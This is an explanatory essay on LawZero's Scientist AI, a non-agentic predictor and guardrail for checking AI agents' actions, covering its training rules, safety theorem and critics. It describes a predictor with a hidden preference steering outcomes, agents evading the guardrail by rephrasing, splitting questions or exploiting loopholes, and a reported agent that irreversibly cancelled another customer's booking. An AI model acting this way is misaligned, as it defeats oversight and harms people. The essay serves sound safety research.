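Logs and monitors do not change the oracle itself. Scientist AI is the most developed attempt to build an oracle that people could trust, even to check an agent's actions. It comes from a team led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to build it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. The paper listed three uses: speeding up science, checking the actions that agents propose, and helping people build smarter AI more safely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* presented the formal safety case in July 2026.

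Bengio summarised the idea on the 80,000 Hours podcast: "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety." In the formal safety case, honesty mostly supports the claim that the oracle has no goals of its own, and a guardrail has to support the further claim that nothing harmful follows from the oracle's answers.

### From claims to probabilities

An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so it learns to imitate the people who wrote it, possibly including their motives. Scientist AI's developers would rewrite the data before training. A program would label direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proved statements as facts, and turn everything else into a record of who said it and when. "Our product is safe" would become "Company X stated on this date that its product is safe", which is true whether or not the product is safe.

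The central component, called the Predictor, then learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe after starting from a broad set of initial beliefs, P₀, and updating on the *n* records in the data, Dₙ:

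Pₙ(statement) = P₀(statement | Dₙ)

Nobody can calculate this exactly for so many statements, so a neural network approximates it.

The data contain the company's claim that its product is safe but not whether the claim is true, so the Predictor treats the product's safety as a hidden variable. A second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might account for the data, and it must always include that claim among them. If the product being safe would better explain the laboratory measurements and hundreds of customer reviews, the probability that it is safe rises. The safety case assumes, without proof, that such facts will usually explain the data better than a record of who repeated whom.

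Separating claims from facts would help with an agent's reports about its own work. In the online shop, an agent's report that the archive held only duplicates entered the history as a fact, and the estimated chance of losing needed records fell from 0.3 to 0.02. In a Scientist AI system, the history would show only that the agent had made the report. Suppose an agent writes such a report 90% of the time when deletion is safe and 40% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance of losing records is then

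(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.16

That is still above a limit of 0.1, so the scaffold would reject the deletion. But the sorting program has to handle every new message and tool result correctly while the agent is working. So far the team has specified what the program must do, but not an algorithm for doing it.

In the last stage, a scaffold returns a probability, or a blank if the guardrail estimates that releasing the probability would be too harmful.

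### Training without a stake in the outcome

An accurate predictor can still have hidden goals. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then makes the prediction come true by playing badly.

Consequence-invariant training aims to remove any reason to do this. Developers may score the Predictor on how well its probabilities fit a fixed set of data, but they may not reward, rank or select it based on the effects of its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, as well as saving several versions of the Predictor and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out best in use. The Predictor can still forecast the consequences of an action, and developers can add later events to the data for the next training run.

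*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* illustrates the idea with a random walk. A number, *z*, moves one step right or left each turn, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. As long as the forecast chance of a step to the right is between 1/4 and 3/4, the true chance equals the forecast.

Suppose *z* starts at 0 and a predictor has a hidden preference for 10. It forecasts 3/4 whenever *z* is below 10 and 1/4 whenever *z* is above 10. *z* then rises by half a step per turn on average, reaches 10 after about 20 turns and stays near it. Every forecast is correct, so an accuracy test wouldn't reveal the preference.

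A symmetry does reveal it. Nothing in the data distinguishes right from left, so a predictor with no stake in the outcome should behave the same way if someone swaps them. If *b*(*z*) is the amount by which the forecast at *z* exceeds 1/2, this means that

*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*)

The predictor that prefers 10 gives a forecast of 3/4 at both 5 and −5. Its *b* is therefore 1/4 at both points, but the rule requires *b* to have opposite signs there.

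The rule still allows some predictors that push *z* towards particular values. A predictor that always pushes *z* back towards 0 obeys the rule, because that behaviour is its own mirror image. So does one that pushes *z* towards 10 when *z* is positive and towards −10 when it is negative. Bengio's team acknowledges this and adds that how much the rule protects depends on how many such symmetries the Predictor's questions can express, which they haven't analysed.

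In general, the definition covers every way of swapping future outcomes that P₀ treats as equally likely, without changing the past. The team proved that the exact posterior meets this definition. Because a half-trained network makes lopsided errors by accident, the requirement applies to the training process rather than to every Predictor it produces. The team concedes that this requirement is hard to check from outside.

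An agent can reintroduce the preference. If a scaffold's goal is to get *z* to 10, it can release 3/4 every turn, and a perfectly disinterested Predictor will confirm that each forecast is correct. This is why the safety case requires explicit, audited rules for choosing among self-consistent forecasts. A customer can also reintroduce a preference by trying two predictors and keeping the one whose agents finish more tasks. This selects a predictor for its consequences, even if both developers followed the training rule.

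### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training is partly random, so the same procedure can produce many different Predictors. The main theorem limits the chance of getting a dangerous one:

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The designers name a harmful event, H, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. A Predictor is "dangerous" if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with releasing nothing. The log-odds of an event with probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). These probabilities come from the exact posterior, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't make a Predictor count as dangerous.

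Both factors are defined using bands of Predictors with similar training loss, which measures how far each Predictor is from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If at most one in a billion Predictors in each band is dangerous, and training can multiply that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If R_shell is 0.01 instead, the bound is 10, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

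The proof takes the chance that training ends in each band, multiplies it by the share of dangerous Predictors in that band, and adds up the results. Every share is at most C_bad × R_shell, and the chances add up to 1, so the total is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

The team argues that the two factors are small, which is the difficult part to show, but does not prove it. For R_shell, the argument is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the team's example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users takes 100 misjudged turns with each of them. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes all 10,000.

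The team offers that number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors in a neural network are often far from independent, because the network treats similar situations alike. A Predictor that underestimates the harm of gradual flattery could misjudge most of those 10,000 turns for the same reason. If one Predictor in 100 has that blind spot, R_shell is at least about 0.01. In an appendix to the safety case, the team acknowledges that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors line up with directions in which the network can vary freely without raising its training loss much. No one has measured how often this happens.

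The argument about C_bad is that nothing in the training signal points towards dangerous Predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. This is plausible, and it is an advantage over rewarding a model for results. But nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would disprove a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

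The wider case also assumes that nobody has chosen the data to steer the posterior, that the Predictor interprets statements as intended, and that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. A simpler result doesn't depend on the argument about C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior and its risk approaches the posterior's, but this supports the safety case only if the posterior is safe.

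### How the guardrail estimates harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops a forerunner of the guardrail. It considers a set of theories that all fit the data, exactly one of which is right. Averaging their estimates of harm can give far too low a figure if the correct theory is outnumbered by theories that predict less harm. Using the highest estimate avoids this, but then even the least plausible theory could block every action. The paper's compromise is to multiply each theory's estimate by that theory's plausibility, then use the unweighted estimate from the theory with the largest product.

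For deleting the shop's archive, the theories might be:

| What the archive contains | Plausibility | Chance of losing needed records | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Assorted old files | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Legal records | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The products add up to an average of about 0.16. The cautious method uses the theory about legal records and gives 0.9. With a limit of 0.2, averaging would permit the deletion and the cautious method would block it.

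Bengio and colleagues proved that the cautious estimate is eventually at least as high as the true chance of harm if the observations are independent and come from an unchanging process. An agent's observations don't meet this condition, because each action affects what the agent sees next. So they developed a second method, which keeps a theory only if its plausibility is at least a set fraction of the combined plausibility of that theory and all the more plausible ones. It then uses the highest estimate among the theories it keeps. With a fraction of 0.05, the theory about legal records stays and the estimate is 0.9, but with a fraction of 0.2, that theory drops out and the estimate falls to 0.2.

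They tested the methods in a game with ten actions. The machine exploded if a reward was too high, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. The game had 1,024 possible reward patterns, all equally likely at first. For the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, the fraction would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. But over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a fraction close to zero rejected almost every action. With a fraction close to 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. In between, the method did about as well as simple averaging.

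The 2026 guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimate instead of searching for a cautious theory. For each answer, it compares two log-odds:

increase in risk = log-odds of H if the scaffold releases the answer − log-odds of H if it returns a blank

If the increase is at least α, the threshold for a single answer, the scaffold returns the blank. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests estimating a range for the chance of harm and acting on its upper end. The scaffold could then release the answer, withhold it or defer the decision.

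In LawZero's example, someone asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. The guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns a blank. The formal rule, however, compares that 30% with the risk of harm if the scaffold returns nothing. If that risk is 1%, the answer multiplies the odds of harm by about 42. If it is already 29%, because the asker has nearly everything it needs, the answer raises the odds by only about 5%. That is an increase of 0.048 in log-odds, so a guardrail with a threshold α of 0.05 would release the answer.

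An agent's proposed action has to be compared with some conservative default action. Doing nothing is usually a safe default when a billing run is late, but it may not be when an agent is halfway through moving a database.

*AI Safety*, which Bengio wrote with Qinghua Lu, describes a case, reported by ABC News, in which such a check might have helped. An Australian man asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it tested this by removing the first person on the list. The man told it to undo the change, but it couldn't. A good Predictor would probably have predicted a high chance that another customer would lose their place. But the guardrail would have stopped the agent only if its designers had counted that loss as harm.

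Designers can define H in ordinary language, for example as "someone suffers a serious loss they didn't agree to", and the Predictor can take several interpretations into account. A definition like this could cover the shop's invoices even if nobody had thought of them, so it is clearly better than asking only whether the website will go down. But it could also block a lot of legitimate business, such as a price cut that ruins a competitor.

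According to the safety case, a definition of harm able to withstand optimisation pressure "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem", but H can be imperfect because the definition affects only the guardrail and the analysis. That is reasonable for a Predictor with no motive to exploit a gap in the definition. But a scaffold that searches 1,000 plans for the one most likely to succeed will tend to find plans that exploit such gaps. A related open problem listed in the 2024 paper is how to ensure that the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

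### A hundred small increases in risk

The exploding game also shows how a limit on single actions can fail over a whole run. One guardrail used the true theory and limited the chance of an explosion to 0.1 per action, but the machine still often exploded. If each of the 25 actions in a game has a 0.1 chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

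The 2026 safety case has two thresholds. The guardrail applies α to each answer, while A_safe limits the extra risk from the whole period of use. Suppose α is 0.1 and an agent receives 100 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05. Every answer passes the guardrail, but if the effects add, the log-odds rise by 5 in total, which multiplies the odds of harm by e⁵, or about 148. A risk of one in 10,000 becomes about 1.5%, and a risk of one in 1,000 becomes about 13%.

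The scaffold could divide a total budget among the answers. An A_safe of 0.5 would allow the odds of harm to rise by about 65% in total. Each of 100 answers could then add 0.005, and each of the 8,000 answers in the earlier loop could add about 0.00006. To enforce even the looser limit, the guardrail would have to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1.005 in 1,000, and the Predictor's own errors would probably be much larger than that difference. The scaffold could instead keep a running total and return only blanks once the budget runs out. At 0.05 per answer, that would happen after ten answers.

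A running total works only if the increases add up to the overall effect, which depends on how the guardrail measures them. Let L_k be the log-odds of harm if the agent receives the first *k* answers and nothing afterwards. If the guardrail measures the effect of each answer as L_k − L_(k−1), the 100 effects add up to L₁₀₀ − L₀, because the terms in between cancel. But the rule in the safety case changes one answer and leaves the treatment of all other questions unchanged, so the effects needn't add up to the overall effect.

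For example, an agent might ask for the same dangerous fact in two different wordings. If the scaffold is going to answer one, withholding the other doesn't reduce the risk. The guardrail can therefore estimate that each answer adds no risk and release both. Withholding both would also satisfy the rule, since either answer alone would then raise the risk, but the scaffold would have to search for that solution.

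Answers can also do more harm together than the sum of the harm each does separately, as the three salary averages did. The guardrail may take earlier questions into account, which would help it catch such combinations.

Bengio's team recognises that a harmless-looking series of answers could exceed the overall limit, so anyone using the system has to work out how the two thresholds are related in their own case. The team leaves running totals, periodic resets and changing values of α to future work.

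### What the safety case excludes

The theorem covers only the danger of a Predictor acquiring goals of its own. The whole system may still "be agentic even if the Predictor Q is not", because the scaffold can query an untrusted agent as well as the guardrail.

The Scientist AI safety case does not cover the safety of agentic scaffolds, which excludes every agent that asks the Predictor questions. The agent decides which questions to ask, how to describe the situation and what to do when the Predictor returns a blank. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, but an agent can undo this protection by sending its own history, as it can with an oracle that is reset after each run.

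The theorem also doesn't cover misuse, so it gives no protection against a hostile agent. A more accurate Predictor gives such an agent better predictions of which of its plans will work. The guardrail may refuse to answer, but only if it can infer the agent's purpose from what the agent sends.

Adversarial questions matter because the accuracy results describe the questions that people and programs typically ask. After any finite amount of training, a few unusual questions may still get confident wrong answers. If one question in 100,000 does, a person who asks three a day has about a 1% chance of getting such an answer within a year. An agent that asks ten a second would get about nine a day, and more if it searched for high scores. The team expects the design to resist some attacks, such as instructions hidden in web pages, because these would enter the system only as a record that someone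 wrote them. That is unlikely to help with a well-formed question that the system happens to answer confidently and wrongly.

The guarantee also covers only one Predictor. If an agent splits its questions between two services, each service's guardrail compares only that service's answer with a blank answer.

The theorem's definition of danger also excludes errors caused by too little data or computing power, which may be the most common problem for a careless agent. If the Predictor underestimates the value of an archive because it has seen few like it, the invoices are still lost, even though the Predictor isn't dangerous in the theorem's sense.

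Public descriptions can make the safety case sound broader than it is. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presents it as support for an AI that watches, judges and blocks the models people already use. In LawZero's announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), one of the organization's directors calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring frontier systems. The same announcement states that the argument doesn't by itself cover misuse, one-off mistakes or larger agentic systems.

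Bengio doesn't treat the Predictor as sufficient either. He and Lu recommend combining it with limits on what the agent can access, independent checks, and monitoring that the agent can't detect or influence. In the gym case, a booking system that checked permissions would have refused the cancellation without any forecast.

### Objections and replies

In a LessWrong discussion of the 2025 proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter argued that a powerful enough predictor would form hypotheses about itself. The commenter said its behaviour could then look as if it had lasting goals wherever its model of the world was wrong, even if it had no hidden goals. The 2026 design allows for the Predictor modelling the effects of its own answers. The argument for its safety is that errors cause serious harm only if they are coordinated, and that nothing in training would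 coordinate them. This is a good answer for scattered errors, but it again depends on the unproved claim that dangerous patterns are rare.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another LessWrong post, objects that the proposal doesn't adequately address what would happen if it succeeded, and that a Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as agents. LawZero's answer is to put any agency in code that people can inspect. But the combined system would still be an agent, so the objection is strong for the system as a whole, even if LawZero is right about the Predictor.

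The Predictor might also know something that its answers don't reveal. Bengio addresses this problem, known as "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), in his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. He argues that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, so people can trust it when it is highly confident. A guardrail will tend to block an action if the missing knowledge shows up as uncertainty about harm, but will allow it if the missing knowledge shows up as a confident estimate that the action is safe. The formal case rules out the second outcome only for an ideal that training approaches, and it describes the problem as only partly solved.

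Some critics doubt that any filter can be reliable. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a guardrail can't reliably block every harmful request to a more capable model, and that if the guardrail were equally capable, there would be little reason to use the untrusted model. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model able to produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists only if an algorithm can decide whether each output breaks the rules. If no algorithm can, any filter that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. Neither result shows how often a good guardrail would fail, and the Scientist AI safety case claims only a low probability of harm.

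There is also the practical objection that customers want agents. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, Bengio has extended the design and believes the same Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics reply that the approach may be less solid in practice, and that it may arrive too late because the leading models are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. The published theorem excludes agentic scaffolds, so it doesn't support the claim about agents. LawZero describes agentic extensions as current research.

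### What LawZero had built by late 2026

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic donors and was still building its system in November 2026. Canada and Germany have jointly committed up to $300 million, according to an announcement on PR Newswire. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale.

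The full design requires training a Predictor from scratch, because starting from an ordinary language model would bring in the imitation the design is meant to avoid. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the team's more immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. One staff member hoped to work with companies such as the Canadian developer Cohere. The theorem wouldn't automatically cover the guardrail, since it applies only to a Predictor that meets the training requirements.

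In late November, LawZero's research page listed theoretical papers and an experiment on whether existing language models can detect changes to their own internal activity, but no test of a trained Scientist AI Predictor. The safety case proposes experiments that could begin to fill this gap. Researchers could check whether a Predictor answers consistently when they paraphrase or translate a question, and whether it distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X". They could also train many Predictors from different random starts, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones.
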